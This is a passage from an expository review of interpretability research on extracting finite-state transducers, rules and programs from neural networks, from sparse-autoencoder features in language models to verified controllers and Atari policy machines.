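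Another approach restricts where the variables can be. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not by itself determine which part of the network represents which variable. Assigning each variable its own block of neurons or coordinates settles this. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) combines separate blocks with interventions on several variables at once and a penalty for maps that ignore real causal influences, but acknowledges that a sufficiently complex map could still pass.

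Geiger and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the theorem. They are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm for which such a map exists, since the map lets researchers control the network in terms of that algorithm. But they think a contrived map does not provide a good explanation, because it is unlikely to predict what the network will do with new kinds of input. Testing the map on more examples of the same kind is not enough, since the maps for random networks passed that test. They cite a study that located variables with linear maps and used them to predict a language model's behaviour on changed versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

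## Neurons and features of language models as transducers

A table describing everything a language model does would be far too large to read. A researcher can instead try to describe one part at a time, as with the quotation cell in the second section. This requires parts with simple behaviour, which neurons often lack.

### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons, and give each feature its own direction in the space of activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for these directions. From an activation vector $x$, it computes

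$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is its activation. Training adjusts the directions, the weights $W_e$ and the constants $b$ and $b_e$ to bring the sum close to $x$, with a penalty that keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero.

### Features that activate each other through the text

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a transformer with one attention layer followed by one layer of 512 neurons. They found groups of features that resemble finite automata. In such a group, one feature raises the probability of certain tokens, and if the model outputs one of them, another feature becomes active at the next position.

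One group produces names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, which are common in program code. It consists of a feature that is active on text in capitals and a feature that is active on underscores:

```
              model writes an underscore
         +----------------------------------+
         |                                  v
     Capitals                          Underscore
         ^                                  |
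         +----------------------------------+
              model writes text in capitals
```

After ARRAY, the first feature is active and makes an underscore more likely. If the model writes one, the second feature becomes active and makes another word in capitals more likely. The arrows show only likely continuations, so the model can also write something else and end the name.

The memory of this machine is in the generated text. The two features are in the last layer, after attention, so their activations at one position affect only the prediction of the next token. Forcing the underscore feature on after a different token would make the model more likely to write a word in capitals next, but would have no other effect on later positions. The models in the previous section that wrote down each state also used their output as memory.

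The capitals feature therefore doesn't influence the underscore feature while the model is only reading a text. If the underscore feature simply outputs 1 on every underscore, a Mealy machine with one state could describe its response to text. The loop appears only when the model reads its own output, and the resulting system is closer to the probabilistic automata of the sixth section. Bricken and colleagues note that the model learned these features to predict text in which capitals and underscores alternate, not so that the features would work together. They suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on text it has generated, might produce features adapted to each other.

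Some of these features group histories much as a minimal machine would. The tokenizer gives common Chinese characters one token each and splits many others into a prefix and a suffix. One feature is active on complete characters and suffixes, and another on prefixes. This grouping makes sense because complete characters and suffixes can both be followed by another complete character or a new prefix.

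The number of states also depends on the size of the autoencoder. With 512 features, a single feature covered base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. It formed a loop on its own, because it raised the probability of tokens that activated it again. With 4,096 features, three features covered base64, one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. A machine with one base64 state does not capture the difference between the letter and digit features. The digit feature makes another digit much less likely, because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token.

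### Neuron to Graph

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, describe each neuron by the contexts that activate it. They take the 20 training texts that activate the neuron most strongly and use ten of them to build a graph:

1. In each text, they find the token with the highest activation, then add the preceding tokens one by one until the activation is at least half of what it was in the full text.
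2. They replace each context token with a padding token to see how much the activation falls.
3. They replace the important tokens with likely alternatives, which they get from a small language model called DistilBERT. They keep the new texts that still activate the neuron at least half as strongly.
4. They store the texts in a tree that starts at the activating token and runs backwards through the context. Unimportant tokens become "ignore" nodes, which match anything.

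To predict the neuron's activation on a new token, one reads the text backwards from that token while following the tree. If the text matches a complete path, the prediction is the activation stored at the end of that path.

Foote and colleagues built graphs for all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer transformer in about 48 hours on one graphics processor. They tested each graph on the other ten texts, counting a neuron as firing if its activation was above half its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicts, and F1 combines the two. One baseline looks up only the current token, and the other also requires the previous five tokens to match.

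| Layer | Graph: precision | Graph: recall | Graph: F1 | Token lookup: F1 | Lookup with context: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs describe neurons in early layers fairly well and those in late layers poorly. Foote and colleagues explain that later neurons often respond to abstract concepts, which many words can express, while the graphs match exact tokens. Even these scores may overstate how well the graphs work, because the test texts are among those that activate the neuron most, and the transformer uses an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret.

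Such a graph has no loops, so if its longest path contains $k$ tokens, its predictions depend only on the last $k$ tokens. Maass and Sontag proved the same limit for recurrent networks with Gaussian noise. A graph with this limit cannot fully describe the quotation cell. The method would store the text `"xyc` as the path "c, anything, anything, quotation mark". A longer quotation needs another path, so a graph built from short quotations fails on long ones. The stored path also matches `"b"c`, where the last letter is outside the quotation, because "anything" includes a closing mark. The three-state table gets both cases right because its Inside state loops back to itself on every letter and a quotation mark leads out of it.

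Foote and colleagues leave out the ignore nodes when they draw the graphs, which can hide this limit. One neuron depends on the token "idae", as in the scientific name Gekkonidae, at varying distances. The drawing shows this dependence but not the distance, which is fixed for each path in the underlying tree.

Foote and colleagues also found a neuron that responds to repeated sequences of many unrelated tokens. They found it by searching the graphs for tokens that appear as both context and activating tokens. A transducer, with or without loops, would be a poor description of a general repetition detector. Even a machine that only detects whether each individual token has occurred before needs $2^{50{,}000}$ states for a vocabulary of 50,000, for the same reason as the 20-letter machine in the eighth section.

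### Rules, patterns and programs

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, note that relatively few researchers have tried to extract formal rules from ordinary trained transformers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the attention heads in GPT-2 small and described the resulting features by three kinds of rule:

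- A skip-gram rule requires an earlier token. One feature is active on "then" if "If" came before it.
- An absence rule describes a token that suppresses the feature. Another feature is active on "com" after "://", as in a web address, but "twitter" weakens it by drawing attention away from "://".
- A counting rule depends on how often something has occurred. A third feature tends to be more active when "games" has occurred several times.

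About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, though features in later layers were harder to describe. More than a quarter of first-layer features also had absence rules, which are easy to miss if one looks only at texts that activate the feature. The test used equal numbers of strongly activating and non-activating texts, so it doesn't show how often the rules would be wrong on ordinary text, where most features are rarely active.

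Simplified to yes-or-no conditions, these rules correspond to Mealy machines of very different sizes:

| Rule | States in the minimal Mealy machine |
|---|---|
| "then", if "If" has occurred | 2 |
| "com", if "://" has occurred and "twitter" has not | 3 |
| "games" has occurred at least five times | 6 |
| Any of 100 skip-gram rules, each with its own two tokens | $2^{100}$ |
| One word has occurred more often than another | infinitely many |

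The fourth machine needs a state for every combination of earlier tokens, but the list of rules is only 100 lines long. For this kind of feature, the list is a much better description than a transition table.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) describes features with patterns modelled on regular expressions, a standard notation for regular languages. An element of a pattern can be an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category such as "political title". Elements can be put in sequence, treated as alternatives or made optional, but they can't be repeated without limit, so these patterns have no loops either. A language model also has to judge what belongs to a category, so two patterns, unlike two deterministic transducers, can't be compared exactly.

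The patterns were about as accurate as descriptions in ordinary language. When Boggust and colleagues generated descriptions of the same feature from different samples of text, they got identical patterns 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that use ordinary language. They also asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that would or would not activate a feature. On 9 of 12 features, the experts did at least as well with the patterns as with ordinary descriptions.

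In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), a language model writes Python functions that predict which earlier tokens an attention head attends to. The method ranks them by how much their predictions overlap with the head's actual attention pattern. Python programs can count without limit and compare any two tokens, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent.

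None of these methods produces a transducer with loops for a feature of a language model. Published work that does so seems very rare, if it exists.

### A feature that tracks a count without controlling it

Even a feature that matches part of a machine perfectly may play no role in the network's computation. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Shrivastava et al., 2024) tests this on two-layer transformers that had learned artificial languages. One language consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, such as "+ 3 5". To finish an expression correctly, a model has to track how many parts are still missing. This count starts at 1. An operator with $n$ operands adds $n - 1$, and a digit subtracts 1, so one part is missing after "+ 3".

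Menon and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the first layer and found a feature that was active exactly when the count was 1. They fixed the feature at its maximum, zero, or the negative of its maximum, and let the model continue four unfinished expressions. The expressions needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more parts, and the model wrote exactly that many in every case. In a language of simple English sentences, changing a feature that was active only on adjectives had no visible effect on the share of adjectives or the grammar.

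The model might still use a count, since other features could contain the same information or the second layer could recompute the count from the tokens. But this feature does not control the output, which nobody could have known from its activations alone.

The features also depended on how Menon and colleagues trained the autoencoder. Autoencoders with a penalty on the size of the activations, the kind that Bricken and colleagues used, consistently failed to find interpretable features. Those that kept only the few strongest features at each position often succeeded. Menon and colleagues then added a training term that favors features with predictable effects on the output. They report that the resulting features were often interpretable and causally relevant.

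### Replacing features with descriptions in ordinary language

A stricter test of a description replaces the network's real activations with the description's predictions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, did this for one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. They first approximated the layer with a transcoder, a network like a sparse autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input. Their transcoder had 32,768 features and kept only the 32 strongest at each position. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature. Another model, Llama 3 8B, used the explanation and the text to predict how active the feature would be.

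Using the transcoder with its real activations raised the prediction loss to about that of a Pythia model after 25% of its training. Replacing all the activations with predictions from the explanations raised it further, to the level of a model after only 10% to 15% of training. Setting the layer's output to zero raised the loss about as much, so predicting that every feature is always inactive would have worked almost as well as using the explanations. Even this result required rescaling the predictions to match how often and how strongly each feature is really active. Without that, the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

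Paulo and Belrose blame explanations that are too vague. On average, the predictions correctly identified only about 80% of inactive features. At that rate, about 6,500 features at each position are wrongly predicted to be active, compared with 32 that actually are. Even at 99%, there would be over 300 such errors.

By the same arithmetic, thousands of transducer tables that are each right on 99% of tokens could not replace a layer, even though each table looks accurate on its own. In *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of Neuron to Graph, the graphs correctly predicted 99% to 100% of the tokens on which neurons did not fire. These figures are too coarse to show whether the graphs would pass a replacement test.

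*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concerns another use of ordinary language, in which one copy of a language model turns an activation vector into text and a second copy turns the text back into a vector. If the second vector is close to the first, the text identifies the activation. But unlike a transducer's table, the text need not contain any rule for which inputs produce that activation or how the next token changes it.

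## What an extracted machine explains

Once a researcher has a transducer for a network or one of its components, an algorithm can answer many questions about the transducer without anyone reading its transition table. How much the answers reveal about the network depends on how closely the transducer matches it, and someone can have all the right answers and still not understand the network.

### Questions that need only the table

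The quotation cell's machine, with its states Outside, Inside and Escaped, is small enough to check such answers by hand.

An extracted machine can be used to check whether a certain output ever follows a certain event. For example, the event might be a letter with output 0, and the output a 1. Only Outside gives 0 on a letter, and the machine then stays in Outside, where every symbol produces 0. A 1 therefore never comes directly after such a letter. It can come one symbol later, because a quote leads to Inside and a letter there produces 1. In general, the algorithm lists the states the machine can be in after the event, then follows the transitions until it finds the output or runs out of new states.

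An algorithm can also find the shortest input on which two networks' machines give different outputs. Suppose a second network learned from novels. Its machine has only the states Outside and Inside, and it treats a backslash like a letter. The algorithm runs both machines on the same strings, shortest first. They first differ on `"\"`, where the three-state machine outputs 0, 1, 1 and the two-state machine outputs 0, 1, 0. Running both networks on these three symbols shows whether the networks also differ there.

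To find out which inputs a machine forgets, one looks for histories that lead to the same state. Some strings even erase everything before them. In the quotation cell's machine, a letter, a backslash and a quote do this together:

| State before | After the letter | After the backslash | After the quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Inside | Inside | Escaped | Inside |
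| Escaped | Inside | Escaped | Inside |

After these three symbols, the machine is in the state Inside, regardless of what came before. No string always puts the parity checker in the same state, because 0 leaves both of its states unchanged and 1 swaps them.

### How far a proved property carries over

Suppose we prove that a machine never breaks a rule, and the machine and the network disagree on 1% of strings from some distribution. The network may still break the rule, but only where the two disagree, so it breaks the rule on at most 1% of strings from that distribution.

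This limit is weak for a network that runs often. The probability of at least one disagreement in $n$ independent strings is $1 - 0.99^n$, which passes 50% at 69 strings and reaches 99.996% at 1,000. The limit is even weaker for rules about rare events, because all the disagreements might fall on the strings that contain the event. If the event occurs in 2% of strings, the network could break the rule in half of those strings. If it occurs in 1% or fewer, the network could break the rule every time. The 1% figure sets no limit on disagreements for strings from a different distribution.

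If two networks have equivalent machines and each disagrees with its machine on 1% of strings, the networks may disagree with each other on up to 2% of strings.

A violation found in the extracted machine is much easier to transfer to the network than a proof, because one run of the network confirms or refutes it. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) based a verification method on this in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. The user writes the rule as an automaton that accepts every permitted string. For a network that should recognise XML documents, the rule might be that every opening tag has a closing tag somewhere after it. A finite automaton can check this rule for a fixed set of tags, although none can recognise XML exactly.

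L\* then builds a machine from the network, and an algorithm checks each conjectured machine against the rule. If the machine accepts a forbidden string, the method runs the network on that string. If the network also accepts it, the error is real. Otherwise, the string is a counterexample that L\* uses to improve the machine. If the machine obeys the rule, the method compares it with the network using random tests, so a finding that the network obeys the rule has only a statistical guarantee.

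In their experiments, this method found errors faster than either random testing alone or extracting a complete machine before checking it. It also often found families of errors. If the path to a forbidden string includes a loop in the machine, repeating the loop gives more strings to try on the network.

### Limiting the gap or removing the network

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, calculate the gap between machine and network instead of estimating it from tests. One of their networks is a small GPT-2 model that plans the manufacturing steps for a part. For each part, they build a tree with one state for each token sequence the model might write. They follow only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5%, cut off very unlikely or very long sequences, and add up the probability they leave out.

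If the finished plans with some property have total probability $p$ in the tree, and the omitted probability is $d$, the probability that the model writes such a plan is between $p$ and $p + d$. For example, if $p = 0.90$ and $d = 0.03$, it is between 0.90 and 0.93. If the tree contains no forbidden plan, the model may still write one, with probability at most $d$.

One version of the model was right on every test part when it always chose the most likely token. Yet it gave over 9% of its probability to plans that it would never produce this way but could produce by sampling. The method is practical here because the plans are short and there are only 7,840 possible parts. Each tree describes one part, so it has no loops and doesn't apply to other inputs.

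Another way to avoid the transfer problem is to use the machine in place of the network. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained recurrent networks to act in partially observable environments. They then extracted controllers, which are Mealy machines with random outputs and transitions, and calculated each controller's expected performance exactly from a model of the environment. On a drone task, the network scored 0.61 in simulations, and a three-state controller had an exact score of 0.58. A leading method without a neural network scored 0.40.

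The guarantee applies only to the controller, and only to the extent that the model of the environment is accurate. The gap between network and controller was larger on some tasks that required one policy for many environments, and on one of these it widened as the network improved. The gap disappeared when Hudák and colleagues let the controller's memory vary continuously, so the limit on memory had caused it.

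These controllers also show that a machine with few states can have a huge table. In one task, a three-state controller can receive about 158,000 observations, which makes about 474,000 combinations of state and observation.

### Moore machines of Atari players

Some researchers extract machines to understand a network rather than to check it. Koul, Fern and Greydanus did this for recurrent networks that play Atari video games, in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018). They trained small networks called quantised bottlenecks, which compress a vector into units with the values −1, 0 or 1 and then reconstruct it. They inserted one bottleneck where the network passes on its activation vector and another where it passes on the features of the current image. If the reconstruction is good, the network plays as before, but its memory and observations now take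 discrete values.

They recorded these values during play, built a Moore machine whose outputs are the player's actions, and minimised it. The method first passed a test on small artificial tasks with known machines, where it recovered the minimal machine in nearly every case. The table gives the best-scoring machine for each Atari game, or the smallest if several scored the same:

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimisation | States after | Distinct observations after |
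|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

The Breakout machine lost points because it never presses the fire button after clearing the first board, a rare event that requires the player to press the button to continue.

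The small machines showed how the players use memory. In the Pong machine, each observation leads to the same next state whatever the current state, so the current image alone determines the action. Each of the three states corresponds to one of the three actions, and a Mealy machine would need only one state. The machines for Bowling and Freeway have a single observation, so these players ignore the image. The Freeway player always moves up, while the Bowling player performs a fixed series of actions and then repeats a loop. Koul and colleagues note that this is hard to see by watching the Bowling player. They did not try to interpret the individual states in any of the games.

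### What minimisation can hide

Two of the same researchers later argued that minimal machines are a poor starting point for this. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) found that minimisation merges states that a person would keep apart. In Pong, for example, images from very different moments of play all led to the same state.

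They start from the machine before minimisation and simplify only the drawing. A long series of states without a branch becomes a single arrow marked with its length, and several arrows between the same two states become one. This makes it easier to see the decision points, the states from which different observations lead to different next states.

They then test whether each decision matters. They remove one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and send the player down the most common branch instead. If the score doesn't fall by more than a set tolerance, the branch stays out. The table gives the number of states, with the number of decision points in brackets, for the smaller of the two bottleneck sizes they used:

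| Task | Original machine | After removing branches | Minimal machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 (0) | 383 (0) | 3 (3) |
| Boxing | 1,274 (0) | 1,274 (0) | 19 (19) |
| Bowling | 608 (5) | 530 (0) | 5 (5) |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 (102) | 1,314 (0) | 30 (30) |
| CartPole | 7 (6) | 4 (2) | 3 (2) |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 (195) | 1,387 (184) | 41 (41) |

The rows for Pong and Boxing support their argument most clearly. The original machines for these games have no decision points, so each is a fixed series of steps, whereas every state in the minimal machines is a decision point.

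A likely reason is that most of the table is empty. The Pong machine has 383 states and 369 observations, which allows 141,327 combinations, and a player that repeats one series of steps meets very few of them. Paull and Unger's 1959 minimisation algorithm handles missing entries and can merge two states unless a recorded entry rules it out. The result is small, but it isn't the unique minimal machine described in the third section. Minimising a complete table can't change any output, but on Lunar Lander, with the larger bottlenecks, the score fell from 204.9 to 147 after minimisation.

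The simplified drawing of another Pong machine had one decision point, at the start of each round. Danesh and colleagues traced the choice to a tiny difference in the ball's position between odd and even rounds. Removing the extra branches did not lower the score, so the difference affected what the player did but not how well it played. The pruned machine no longer gives the same outputs as the network, but it shows which decisions the score depends on.

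In all seven Atari games studied, no decision point remained, so a fixed series of actions was enough. For Pong, this seems to contradict the earlier finding that the player needs only the current image and no memory. Both can be right because these versions of the games contain no randomness. The same actions always lead to the same images, so each image corresponds to a particular time in the game, and either the image or the time is enough to choose the next action. One could find out which of the two a network relies on by showing it an image from another moment in the game.

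The method worked best on small tasks with some randomness. In CartPole, the player must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The pruned machine pushes left or right depending mainly on how fast the pole is tilting, and a person can understand why this works. The machine for Lunar Lander kept 184 decision points and has no such short description. In Atari games with added randomness, different runs mostly passed through different states, and Danesh and colleagues could not easily analyse the machines.

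### From tables to programs

A short program can describe a machine whose table is far too long to read. Suppose a network reads whole numbers from 0 to 99 and outputs the sum of the last five. A Mealy machine needs a separate state for each combination of the previous four numbers, which makes $100^4$ (100 million) states, but a program needs only a few variables and an addition.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) presents MIPS, a method that automates this step for recurrent networks. MIPS searches for a very small network that performs the task perfectly and rewrites its weights in a simpler form. It then clusters the activation vectors and checks whether the clusters are arranged like whole numbers or bits. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all have the form $1.5k + 0.2$, so MIPS can replace them with 1, 2, 4 and 5. Finally, it searches for short formulas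 that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python program.

MIPS labels the states with numbers that it gets from the arrangement of the activation vectors. A bare transition table doesn't record this arrangement. For binary addition, MIPS found four clusters and labelled each with two bits, one for the output and one for the carry, as in addition on paper.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, after Michaud and colleagues had excluded tasks that their networks failed to learn perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest language model, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Some of MIPS's failures came from noise, because a few wrong entries in the table are enough to rule out the right formula. Others came from networks that stored continuous quantities, for instance when they had to find the most common number so far.

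They also used a program verifier to prove that the addition program is correct for all pairs of ten-bit numbers. There are $2^{20}$ such pairs, or about a million, so a computer could also have tested every one.

Correct programs were not always clear. One program for the sum of the last five numbers stores them and adds them up. Another updates five variables with formulas such as $b - c - d - e + x + 480$ and outputs $483 - d$. The program for the logical "and" of two bits contains a condition with six alternatives, although the output depends only on the current two bits. It has four states where a Moore machine needs two, so minimising the table first would have simplified the condition. Minimisation can make a program more or less clear, depending on whether the extra states mean anything to the reader.

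### A correct machine with 10,000 states

Even if a machine matches a network exactly, studying the machine may not explain the network. A correct machine with 10,000 states, numbered but not named, and 50 input symbols has a table of 500,000 entries. Someone who read one entry per second without a break would need almost six days, and would probably still not be able to predict what the network does on a new string.

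This doesn't matter for checking a rule. A computer can search the table for a forbidden output in well under a minute and return the shortest input that causes it. A person can then trace that input's path, perhaps a dozen steps, without knowing anything about the other states. If no input causes the output, the rule against it holds for every string, which is more than most explanations in ordinary language can establish. Someone who only wants to know whether the network is safe for some purpose may need nothing else.

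But that person has to know which rule to check. Few people would think to ask whether a Pong player treats odd and even rounds differently, and Danesh and colleagues noticed that one did only because they had a drawing they could read. Understanding also means being able to say why the network behaves as it does, which requires names for the states that refer to something outside the table, such as "inside a quotation" rather than "state 7,312".

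The number of states is only a rough guide to how hard a machine is to understand. A machine that counts from 0 to 9,999 and starts again has 10,000 states, but one sentence is enough to describe it completely. The pruned Bowling machine has 530 states but only performs a fixed series of actions. The minimal Pong machine has only three states, yet Danesh and colleagues found it hard to interpret. A better measure would be the length of the shortest description that a person can follow, including what the states stand for.

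Very few studies seem to have tested directly whether extracted machines help people understand networks. Related studies suggest how to do so. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a study in which 20 people answered questions about how a group of agents works together. They did better with the new kind of summary than with the baseline. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which people work out an Atari player's next action by hand from a readable version of its policy, and separately rate how much they trust it. Predicting the next action would be too easy with an extracted machine, because anyone can look it up in a table, even one with 10,000 states. A test of understanding would have to take the table away before asking for predictions.
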